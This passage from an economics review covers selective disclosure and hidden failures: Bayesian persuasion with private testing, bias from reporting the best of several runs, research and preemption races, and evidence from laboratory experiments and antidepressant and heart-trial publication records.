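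If the receiver had time for only three results, the owner of a bad project could collect them for 15 and still profit. Felgenhauer and Schulte find that when the sender can show only a limited number of results, persuasion becomes impossible if she has too much at stake.

In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the sender design each test after seeing the results of earlier ones. They consider only equilibria that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. In these equilibria, the sender persuades the receiver less often when testing is private than when it is public, and the receiver gets better information.

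Suppose a conviction is worth 100 to the prosecutor and each test costs him 10. Once a result clears the defendant, the prosecutor knows the defendant is innocent. If the test incriminates innocent people with probability f, another test is worth 100f to him, so he will keep testing if f is above 10%. The judge can therefore trust a single incriminating result only if f is at most 10%. With f at 10%, the prosecutor gets 37 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60, and 81% of those convicted are guilty instead of 50%.

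If a conviction were worth 200, f could be at most 5%, and 90% of those convicted would be guilty. A sender with more at stake is more tempted to keep trying and so has to offer better evidence. Felgenhauer and Loerke likewise find that decisions improve as the sender's stakes rise.

Stopping at a convenient moment does not mislead a Bayesian receiver who sees every result. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and the sender runs the 80% test a second time only if the first result is unfavourable. The receiver's belief that the project is good ends up at

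- 80% after a favourable first result, which happens half the time
- 50% after one result of each kind, which happens 16% of the time
- 6% after two unfavourable results, which happens 34% of the time.

These average 50%, the belief he started with. If she hides the first result whenever the second is favourable, and he thinks she ran only one test, his belief is 80% in the first two cases. He is then wrong in 16% of all cases, always in her favour.

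Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, considers a restriction between these extremes. A sender who discloses one result must also disclose all earlier results, so she can leave out only the most recent ones. She can hide an unfavourable result that comes after two favourable ones, but if it comes first, she must disclose it to show the others. Lou finds that under this restriction, the sender's whole sequence of private tests is equivalent to the choice of a single test.

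### The best of several results

Many tests produce a score instead of a verdict, and luck moves the score up or down from one run to the next. Someone who runs such a test n times and reports only the best score will on average report more than the true level. If the luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average excess is

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. For n = 2, there is a shortcut. The better of two scores is their average plus half the gap between them, and the gap is 1.13 on average, so the excess is 0.56.

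| Number of runs (n) | Average excess of the best score | Standard deviation of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |

Suppose a method's true score is 70 and the standard deviation between runs is 2. The best of ten runs then averages 73.1. A receiver who knows there were ten runs subtracts 3.1 and is right on average. If he thinks there was only one, he overestimates the method by 3.1 points on average. Averaging the published scores from many such senders would not help him, because they are all biased upward. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that privately tries several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes the best.

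A suspicious receiver makes the opposite mistake with honest senders. If he assumes ten runs when there was only one, he underestimates the method by 3.1 points. Suppose he knows that half of all senders run the test once and half run it ten times, but cannot tell them apart. If he has no strong prior view of the method, he will subtract 1.5 points from every score. He is then right on average, but he undervalues methods tested once by 1.5 points and overvalues those tested ten times by as much. The same transfer of credit occurs when some senders hide failures and others have no evidence. This transfer also gives honest senders a reason to run more tests.

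A sender who knows her method's true level does best to stop at the first score above a fixed cutoff, set so that the expected improvement from another run equals its cost. If each run costs 0.1 standard deviations, the cutoff is 0.9 standard deviations above the true level. On average, she then makes 5.4 runs and reports a score 1.45 standard deviations above the true level. If the cost falls to 0.01, she makes 38 runs on average and the excess rises to 2.32. A receiver who knows the cost can correct for this excess without knowing how many runs she made. One who still assumes the old cost will overestimate the true level by almost one standard deviation.

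*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies selected samples, including when selection can help the receiver. As the last column of the table shows, the best of ten normally distributed scores varies less than a single score, because very high scores are so rare that the best ones tend to be close together. A receiver who knows that n is 10 and corrects for the selection therefore makes smaller errors than he would with one score picked at random.

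The effect of selection depends on how luck is distributed. If scores follow an exponential distribution, whose long upper tail produces occasional flukes, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a single score, and selection makes the receiver's estimate worse. In any case, he would do better to see all ten scores, since their average has a standard deviation of only 0.32 when luck is normally distributed.

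When a test has only two results, the effect of secret repetition depends on which mistake the test makes. Repetition ruins the prosecutor's test, which sometimes incriminates the innocent, because with enough tries everyone fails it. But if bad projects never pass a test and good ones pass 30% of the time, then after up to ten tries 97% of good projects have passed and no bad ones have, so the receiver learns more from the best result than from a single try. He can trust a pass without knowing the number of tries, but he needs that number to interpret the absence of a reported pass.

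### Doing without commitment

The prosecutor with two tries got back to a 60% conviction rate by choosing a stricter test. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, show that a sender can often do this even if the receiver is unsure how many tries she has. In their model, she designs her tests in private, chance determines how many she can run, and she shows whichever results she likes. The receiver knows only how likely each number of tests is. There is still an equilibrium in which she does as well as with full commitment, provided that two conditions hold:

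- She can always run at least one test.
- The receiver has a "punishing" response, which would be reasonable under some belief and which she never prefers, whatever the truth, to a response she would get under commitment.

A biased sender always meets the second condition, because the response she likes least (acquittal, for the prosecutor) is the same whatever the truth is.

In one of their examples, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver adopts it if he is at least 75% sure it is good. With commitment, the seller would choose a test that every good product and a third of bad ones pass, and the receiver would adopt two thirds of the time. If there is instead a 50% chance after each test that she can run another, she chooses a test that only a fifth of bad products pass, runs it as often as she can and shows a pass if she gets one.

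A pass makes the receiver 75% sure that the product is good, which is enough for him to adopt it. He would be 83% sure if he took the pass at face value, but he knows that the seller may have had several tries, over which a third of bad products pass. The seller does as well as she would with commitment, and the receiver learns exactly as much.

This differs from Felgenhauer and Loerke's finding that private testing helps the receiver. Their sender pays for each test, so how long she keeps testing depends on her stakes. In Arieli and Stewart's model, the sender doesn't control how many tests she can run, but she can compensate in advance when she designs the test.

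The result shows only that such an equilibrium exists, and in its basic form it allows the receiver to hold any belief after unexpected evidence. Even if the seller ran a different test that proved the product was good, the receiver could still treat it as bad. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) rule this out in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. Their sender first runs a public test and may then run more tests in secret, much as a drug company can run further trials after its registered ones.

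The prosecutor can still reach his commitment payoff in this model. An incriminating result already gets him a conviction, and the other result proves innocence, so he would gain nothing from further tests. It is different when the receiver has a middle option. Suppose an investor puts 2 into a project if it has at least a 1/3 chance of being good, 3 if the chance is at least 2/3, and nothing otherwise. The chance starts at 1/4, and the sender wants as much investment as possible:

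1. With commitment, her best test raises the investor's belief to 1/3 three quarters of the time and lowers it to 0 otherwise. He invests 1.5 on average.
2. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that she can secretly run a decisive test afterwards. When the belief is 1/3, she will run it if she can and show the result if the project is good, because he then invests 3 instead of 2.
3. An investor who sees no such result therefore lowers his belief from 1/3 to 1/5 and invests nothing. The original test no longer works.

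Dai and colleagues show that no equilibrium in this example gives the sender her commitment payoff. Arieli and Stewart agree that their result needs a further condition once the receiver has to believe conclusive evidence. For a biased sender, this condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' condition that she would not gain by proving the truth, whatever belief the best test produces.

In the investment example, the sender does worse because the investor is uncertain how many tests she can run. If he knew the number, she could use up her remaining tests on ones that reveal nothing and show him the results, proving that she was hiding nothing. If he is nearly sure of the number, there is an equilibrium in which she does almost as well as she would with commitment. If the number has no upper limit, there is also an equilibrium in which she reveals the truth in the public test, because he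 assumes the worst about anything left open. It is hard to say which equilibrium a real sender and receiver would settle on.

Arieli and Stewart also require that the sender can always run at least one test. They show that the commitment outcome can withstand some risk of having no test only if the sender's least preferred response sometimes occurs whatever the truth is. For the prosecutor, that response is acquittal. Under the prosecutor's best test, the judge never acquits a guilty defendant, so even a tiny risk of having no test rules out the commitment outcome.

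The damage may still be small. If the prosecutor has no test in 10% of cases, the judge has to acquit in those cases. Otherwise the prosecutor would stay silent whenever a result cleared the defendant. The prosecutor can still get convictions for 27 guilty and 27 innocent defendants out of 100, or 54% instead of 60%.

### Why tests are often pass or fail

A sender who may have nothing to show also has reason to design her tests differently. In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, Shishkin (2023) lets the sender in the uncertain-evidence model choose her own test. The test's reliability is the chance that she obtains proof of the result. The receiver accepts the project if he expects it to be at least as good as his alternative, whose value the sender does not know.

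If the reliability of proof is low, the sender chooses a pass/fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above some mark. If it is high, she chooses a test that reports intermediate quality exactly but groups together everything at the bottom and everything at the top. She gains nothing by distinguishing between bad results, because she would hide them all. Grouping the top results lets fairly good projects share the credit of excellent ones. As proof becomes less reliable, silence becomes less suspicious and she hides more results, until the bottom and top groups meet and the test reports only pass or fail.

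The pass mark also depends on whether the receiver can see which test she chose when she shows no result. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver's alternative also lies in that range, is most likely to be worth 0.6, and becomes steadily less likely on either side. Solving Shishkin's model for this case gives the following marks:

| Reliability | Pass mark if the choice of test is visible | Pass mark if it is hidden |
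|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 72% or more | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At a reliability of 90%, for example, the test also reports the exact quality of projects between 0.24 and 0.35. Shishkin proves that the pattern in the table holds generally. As reliability rises, the pass mark rises if the choice of test is visible and falls if it is hidden. As long as the test is pass/fail, the pass mark is always higher when the choice is hidden.

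A higher pass mark makes more projects fail, and these projects are worse than the average project whose sender stays silent, because many silent senders simply have no proof. Raising the mark therefore lowers the receiver's belief after silence if he can see the change. If he can't, his belief doesn't fall, so the sender sets the mark higher. As she obtains proof more reliably, he becomes more suspicious of silence, and she lowers the hidden mark so that she has a pass to show more often. When the test is visible, she lowers the mark as reliability worsens, to make better use of the few times she gets proof.

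*Test Design and Minimum Standards*, by DeMarzo and colleagues, treats the simpler case in which a seller's payoff rises in proportion to the buyer's belief and the buyer does not see which test she chose. According to Shishkin, they find that the seller can choose a test in equilibrium only if it minimizes the buyer's belief when she discloses nothing, and that some pass/fail test always does this.

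In the earlier example, where values range from 0 to 6 and the seller has evidence three quarters of the time, the lowest possible belief after silence was 2, and a test with a pass mark of 2 produces it. If the buyer expected a pass mark of 3, his belief after silence would be 2.1. A seller with evidence would then get 3.30 on average with that test, but 3.37 if she secretly lowered the mark to 2.1, so the buyer could not keep expecting a mark of 3.

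Choosing a test in this model is much like choosing a project, because being able to hide bad news makes the sender prefer variation in both cases. In the earlier gamble on 0 or 6, a test that reveals nothing always leaves the receiver's belief at 3, just as if the sender had a project worth 3 for certain. A fully revealing test moves his belief to 0 or 6. If he expects the uninformative test, she can secretly switch to the revealing one, show a 6, and hide a 0, which leaves his belief at 3. This gives her an average of 4.5 when she has evidence.

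Switching to a more revealing test cannot lower the project's value the way switching to a riskier project can, so here the tester's preference for variation only gives the receiver better information.

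## How does hiding failed research affect rivals' choices?

Unlike an investor or a judge, a rival research team is working on the same problem as the firm disclosing its results. A firm that has reached a dead end gains if its rival keeps working on that problem, because the rival then stays away from the firm's next project. The firm therefore has a reason to hide the failure even if nobody is judging the firm.

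Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that can each work on a risky or a safe line of research. The 2013 version of their paper illustrates the model with rough figures for the drug industry:

- The risky drug has a one-in-six chance of working and would be worth $1.4 billion.
- The safe drug is certain to work and is worth $87 million. Developing it costs $63 million on average.
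- The strong firm takes about 15 months on average to get an answer on either drug, and the weak firm takes about 38.

The first firm to succeed with a drug gets its whole value. Each firm sees its rival's successes, which appear as patents, but not its failures or which drug it is working on. If the firms cooperated, both would work on the risky drug until one learned whether it worked, share the result, and then move to the safe drug.

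Competing firms also start on the risky drug, but a firm that learns that it won't work switches to the safe drug without telling anyone. Suppose the weak firm learns this first. If it announced the failure, both firms would race for the safe drug at once, and that race would be worth $6.6 million to the weak firm. If it stays silent, it gets a head start while the strong firm keeps working on the risky drug, which raises the value to $11.1 million.

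### Repeated failures and abandoned successes

Each firm knows that its rival would behave this way, so it becomes more pessimistic the longer the rival announces nothing. Its own lack of results carries no information, because in this model good drugs and dead ends take equally long to reveal themselves. Out of 600 such races, the strong firm has announced nothing after three years in about 171:

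- In 10, the risky drug would work, but the strong firm has no answer yet.
- In 48, the drug is a dead end, but the strong firm has not found out.
- In 113, the strong firm has found the dead end and moved on in silence.

The chance that the drug works has fallen from 17% to just under 6%. Investors draw the same inference from silence in the uncertain-evidence model. At this point the weak firm gives up on the risky drug. Its remaining chance of getting $1.4 billion is worth $79 million, and whether the risky drug succeeded or failed, the firm would still have a chance at the safe one, worth another $8 million. Together these equal the $87 million it would get from succeeding with the safe drug.

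In 58 of the 171 races, or about a third, the weak firm gives up although neither firm has found anything. If it had known this, it would still have put the chance of success at one in six and carried on. Akcigit and Liu call this loss early switching. It adds to the more obvious waste of a firm working on a drug that its rival already knows is a dead end. The strong firm never gives up before it has an answer or sees that its rival has one, so it can waste time on a dead end but does not leave a promising drug too early.

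| | Failures hidden | Failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Research time per successful risky drug, both firms combined | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Research cost per successful risky drug | $499 million | $382 million |

Akcigit and Liu estimate that the two firms lose 12% to 13% of what they could have earned by cooperating, nearly all of it because they repeat each other's failures. This estimate counts only the firms' earnings. Early switching also delays the risky drug by almost four years, which would matter a great deal to patients. The figures come from a simple calibration with two firms, so they show only that the waste could be large.

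The loss is still 12% when the safe drug brings in only $1 more than it costs, because a firm still slightly prefers silence. But a small reward should then persuade it to speak. Akcigit and Liu find that 50 cents would be enough for the weak firm and 20 cents for the strong one. With $10 million at stake, the payments rise to $4.7 million and $1.8 million, still far less than the $22 million they recover. The weak firm needs more because its announcement brings a stronger competitor to the safe drug.

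In this scheme, the rival uses a mediator to pay the firm that reports the dead end. The firm must be able to prove its failure, or it could collect the money for a drug it had barely tested. Akcigit and Liu do not claim that the scheme is practical, because the right payments depend on details that a mediator would rarely know.

Learning from a rival can matter more than having better information. Awaya and Krishna (2019) study a race in which an established firm knows more than a startup about whether an innovation is feasible. They find an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and earns more than the established firm, whose better information gives it less reason to learn from the startup.

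### The winner's curse

In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm wins by getting a good answer. In other races, a firm has to invest before it knows the answer, for example by building a factory or launching a product. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study how hidden failures affect the timing of such investments.

Suppose a project costs 70 to launch and pays 100 if it is good, but only to the firm that launches first. It has a 50% chance of being good. Two firms test it at no cost. A bad project fails each firm's tests after 15 months on average, while a good one never fails. A firm that has seen no failure therefore becomes steadily more confident that the project is good, and launching is worthwhile once the chance of that reaches 70%.

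If firms publish every failure, a project with no failures reaches a 70% chance of being good after 6.4 months. By then, out of 100 projects, the 50 good ones and 21 bad ones have produced no failure in either firm's tests. Both firms try to launch at that moment, because if one waited for more evidence, the other would launch first.

If firms hide every failure, each can rely only on its own tests and needs 12.7 months to reach a 70% chance that its project is good. But they cannot both plan to launch then, because winning would lower that chance to 60%. This is called a winner's curse, where winning is itself bad news. When a project is good, both firms try to launch and each wins half the time. When it is bad, the rival has often dropped out, so the remaining firm wins without a contest. Out of 100 projects, a given firm would therefore win 25 good ones and 17 bad ones.

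Each firm would do better to launch slightly before the other, but launching before 12.7 months would lose money. In equilibrium, each therefore picks a random date from 12.7 months onwards, and half of the planned dates fall after 20 months. As time passes, a firm becomes more confident in the project because of its own tests, but less confident because its rival has not launched. The two effects cancel out, so the chance that the project is good stays at 70%.

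### When publishing failures helps

In this model, firms launch all 50 good projects and about 21 bad ones whether they publish or hide their failures. They earn nothing on average, because the gains from good projects (50 × 30 = 1,500) are offset by the losses from bad ones (21.4 × 70 ≈ 1,500). Publication gives firms better evidence at any given date, but they respond by launching sooner, so they make just as many mistakes.

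The race causes the mistakes. If the two firms shared their results, split the profit and discounted future money at 10% a year, they would wait 2.3 years and launch only about one bad project for every 50 good ones. More publication would help firms that cooperated this way.

Publication can do harm if society loses more from a bad project than the firm does. Suppose society loses 100 from a bad launch instead of 70. It then loses about 640 from the 71 launches and would prefer them to happen later, which favours secrecy. *Negative results in science* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives this as a reason why a cautious planner might favour private results. However, secrecy only postpones the harm here, because firms eventually launch just as many bad projects. If society gains more than firms do from good projects, it prefers earlier launches and therefore publication.

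The results change when the firms differ in how much they publish. If one publishes every failure and the other publishes none, the secretive firm sees both sets of tests, while its rival sees only its own and will not launch before 12.7 months. By then the secretive firm puts the chance of a good project at 84%. Ignoring discounting, it earns 8.6 per project on average and its rival earns nothing, so together they earn more than if both published or both hid their failures. A rule requiring both to publish would remove this gain. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore find that moderate rewards for publishing failures work best, because neither firm publishes when rewards are small and both do when rewards are large.

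The case for publication is stronger when the firm that comes second also earns a reward, because firms then have less reason to rush. If the second prize is large enough, a uniform increase in publication raises the firms' total profit. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policy should make competition less winner-takes-all before promoting openness. Competition in some research fields may already be like this. They cite Hill and Stein's estimate that molecular biology papers receive only 20% fewer citations when a rival publishes first.

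### Too much risk or too little

In both models, a rival's silence makes firms more pessimistic about the risky project. This pessimism is harmful in Akcigit and Liu's model, where a firm cannot win before it knows that the project is good. Pursuing the risky drug eagerly is therefore not dangerous, and a firm that abandons it on suspicion alone takes too little risk. Pessimism can be useful in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, where firms launch too early because they can win before they know that the project is good, and suspicion makes them wait.

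Hidden failures can also cause too much risky research in Akcigit and Liu's model. The rival takes too much risk because it does not know that the project has already failed, whereas with a single sender, the one hiding the bad result takes too much risk. If the safe drug were worth nothing, the firm that found the failure would lose nothing by sharing it.

### When rivals know each other's progress

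Competitors may also learn how capable the other side is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

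e^(mk₁) / [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is low, luck matters a great deal, and if it is high, a small lead almost guarantees victory. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival succeeds, where η measures enmity.

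If two states know that they are equally capable, extra safety makes victory more valuable to each but less likely. Balancing the two gives a safety level of 2/(mη), or 1 if this is higher. With η = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the risk of disaster is as follows:

| Decisiveness (m) | Equal capabilities | One state ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |

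Information about capabilities can therefore lower the risk, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, or raise it, because states that discover they are equally capable cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in highly decisive races. With η = 1 and m at 2 or below, for example, two equal states choose full safety, so discovering that they are equal doesn't lead them to cut it.

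The opposite case is clearest when the state with the better performance always wins. Suppose η = 1 and each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If capabilities are public, the weaker state gives up all safety, the stronger one keeps only as much as its lead allows, and the average risk of disaster is 42%. If each state knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, and the risk is 33%. The difference depends on how widely capabilities vary. If they ranged only from 0 to 1, the risk would be 67% in both cases.

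The race to build the atomic bomb shows that mistaken beliefs about a rival can matter a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that the United States did not know how far Germany had got, and that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Accurate information would have revealed a wide gap between the two countries. But their model compares fixed information conditions, and states in it cannot choose what to reveal, so it cannot be used to predict what happens when a competitor publicises its advances and hides its setbacks.

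A wide gap between rivals is also less reassuring when they are hostile. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and coauthors in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

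## Do experiments and clinical-trial records bear the theory out?

The theory predicts that receivers notice when a sender stays silent or shows only her best results, and lower their beliefs accordingly. It also predicts that senders choose different projects when they control what others see. These predictions need separate evidence. Laboratory experiments test the prediction about receivers closely, and medical trial records show how much senders hold back in practice. The evidence on project choice is much less direct.

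### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in the laboratory. In their game, a sender learns a secret number and either shows it to a receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the number, and the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

*Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) reuses the game and describes it in detail. The number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the sender cannot misreport it. If the receiver guesses g, the sender earns 110 − 20(5 − g)^1.4 points. She earns 110 points from a guess of 5 and 17 from a guess of 2, but loses 29 from a guess of 1. Everyone knows that the sender has the number, so receivers should take silence to mean a 1.

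Receivers may also guess halves, such as 1.5. A receiver who thinks a silent sender is equally likely to have a 1 or a 2 does best by guessing 1.5, so a sender with a 2 prefers to show it. If only whole numbers were allowed, the receiver would do equally well by guessing 1 or 2, and senders with a 2 could stay silent in equilibrium.

Jin and colleagues found that senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback, and senders with low numbers took advantage of this. A sender hiding a 1 gains 46 points when the receiver guesses 2 instead of 1.

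Naive receivers mark silence down too little, so senders can gain on average by hiding bad results, which they cannot do with rational receivers.

Montero and Sheth tried two changes that might have made receivers less naive. In one version, pairs of receivers could discuss the sender's silence for up to a minute before each guessed. In another, the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Neither change significantly affected receivers' guesses, and receivers in every version overestimated the hidden numbers. But senders with middling numbers also made mistakes. They would have earned more by disclosing more often, so receivers' naivety does not explain all of the silence.

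### Evidence picked from a larger pool

In that game, the sender has one piece of evidence and can only show it or hide it. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested what happens when the sender has more evidence than she can show, as in Milgrom's example of a salesman who has twenty test results but whose buyer has time for only five. They recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University.

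The sender sees whether an urn is red or yellow, each equally likely, and draws balls from it. Each ball carries a letter:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender shows the receiver some of the balls she drew, and he states how likely he thinks it is that the urn is red. She earns more the higher his answer, and he does best by answering honestly. Both know how many balls she drew and how many she may show. Each student played 30 rounds in the same role, with a new partner and full feedback each round. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, after the students had had time to learn.

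If the sender draws one ball and shows an A, the chance that the urn is red is 82%. If she draws ten and shows the best one, the chance after seeing an A is only 60%, because 65% of senders with a yellow urn also have an A to show. With 50 balls, nearly every sender has an A, so seeing one leaves the chance at 50%, where it started.

Receivers partly understood this. When shown an A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if the sender had drawn one ball and 64% if she had drawn 50. Some of the difference between 64% and 50% was justified, because a few senders did not show their best ball. Farina and colleagues therefore compared receivers' answers with the best answers they could have given, based on how senders in that version behaved. The table shows, in percentage points, how much receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn.

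| Balls drawn | Balls she may show | Share of permitted balls shown | Overestimate after seeing none | Overestimate after seeing all permitted balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 14.6 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | – | 11.6 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | – | 10.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | – | 4.7 (not significant) |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | – | 11.3 |

Senders who could show all their balls hid about a third of them, somewhat more than the theory allows. Senders with more balls than spaces rarely left a space empty, because they could fill it with a good ball. Receivers made errors of similar size in response to empty spaces and to selected evidence. But selection misled them more overall, because senders who could show everything left spaces empty only some of the time, whereas nearly all the evidence from senders with larger pools was selected.

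Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of two types of receivers can account for these errors. One type reasons correctly, and the other takes what it sees at face value and infers nothing from what it doesn't see.

Farina and colleagues told the students how many balls the sender had drawn, so that mistaken beliefs about this number could not explain the results. Most readers of research do not know how many tests lie behind a published result. The theory of hidden testing predicts that they can also err by misjudging that number.

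Some senders were more honest than the theory assumes. In the two versions of the experiment that Farina and colleagues describe most fully, between 9% and 17% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. In the version where senders could show three of ten balls, deception-averse senders earned 32 points a round on average, compared with 60 for those who followed the theory. Deception aversion differs from a high α, the weight on the truth in the main model. A sender with a high α cares about the real outcome, which disclosure cannot change, so she would still hide a failure once it had happened.

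### Antidepressant trials

Medicine offers an unusual chance to compare the results senders disclose with all the results they have. A manufacturer seeking US approval for a drug must report every mid- and late-stage trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including trials that never appear in a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, used FDA reviews to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants involving 12,564 patients.

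| FDA's verdict | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Of the 51 trials in published articles, 48 (94%) appeared positive, although the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the published articles than in the full data.

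Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were not positive, so non-publication was a strong sign of an unfavorable result, as the uncertain-evidence model predicts. But a doctor could draw that conclusion only if she knew that a trial had taken place, and journals did not list the unpublished ones.

The 11 trials published as if they were positive fit the model less well, because it does not let senders change what their evidence shows. Turner and colleagues judged that the articles on these trials gave a more favourable impression than the FDA's reviews did. A doctor who understood that failures often go unpublished, but believed each published article, would still have been misled, because the FDA considered only 37 of the 48 apparently positive trials (77%) to be positive.

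She also could not have corrected for the bias by reducing every published effect by the same proportion, because the exaggeration ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another. If she had divided all the effects by 1.32, she would have overrated the most exaggerated drug by 28% and underrated the least exaggerated one by 16%. As in the uncertain-evidence model, the senders who hid the most would have gained at the expense of the more candid ones.

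The figures do not show whether manufacturers never submitted the negative trials, journals rejected them, or both. The result is the same for journal readers, but only the first explanation involves a biased sender hiding evidence.

In an update under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones in line with the FDA's verdict. By their count, the share of negative trials reported accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations.

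This improvement came after leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, in 2005, and a 2007 US law required them to report results. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and large trials may be harder to leave unpublished. The counts are also small enough that a single drug can change them a lot. Five of the eight negative trials without an accurate report tested vilazodone, and none of those five was published. All four negative trials of another drug, vortioxetine, were published as negative.

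### Heart trials before and after registration

Researchers who publish every trial may still be able to choose which results to emphasise. A heart trial, for example, can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and much else. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency.

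Kaplan and Irvin found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. The later teams had all registered their trials before publishing them and had to name their main outcome in advance, while none of the earlier teams had registered theirs before publication. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the later teams had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of them might have reported a success, not far from the earlier rate of 57%.

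Chance alone can produce successes of this kind. At the usual 5% significance level, a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome. With ten independent outcomes, it has a 22% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the decline:

- Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
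- Drug companies might have become less involved. In fact, companies provided money or medicines for 23 of the 25 later trials.
- Researchers might have left more of the older failures unpublished. This is unlikely to explain much, because large trials of this kind nearly always appear in print.

It is harder to rule out that the treatments themselves got worse. Approvals of new heart drugs have declined since about 1998. Five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths from all causes, compared with at most one of the later trials. Researchers have less freedom in how they count deaths than in which outcome they emphasise, but this difference between the earlier and later trials could easily be due to chance. Even so, registration became universal in this sample at about the same time as the decline, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of registration from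 other changes.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

A company's trials could look better than others simply because its drugs are better. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives but had different sponsors.

For example, Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%.

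Sponsors could produce this result mainly by designing trials that favour their drugs or by publishing favourable trials more often. Oostrom found little sign of favourable design. Trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in length, dosage and patients regardless of who paid for them, and adjusting for these features made little difference to the sponsorship effect. But most of the effect disappeared when she added unpublished trials to the data. The effect was also smaller after journals began to require registration, although attitudes and other rules were changing at the same time. Some of it may still come from unrecorded features of trial design.

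How much sponsors gain from this depends on how much doctors and regulators already discount sponsored results. If they discount them by the right amount, correcting for sponsorship would not change their decisions. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors discount industry-funded trials, but none that they discount them enough. She roughly estimates that if nobody currently discounts these results, discounting them correctly would reduce psychiatric drug approvals by 10% and prescriptions by 8% to 18%.

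### Does control over disclosure change which projects people choose?

None of these studies directly tests how selective disclosure affects the choice of risky projects. In the experiments, chance determined the secret number or the colour of the urn, so senders had no project to choose. The antidepressant studies by Turner and colleagues include only drugs that the FDA approved, so they cannot show which projects companies abandoned or never started.

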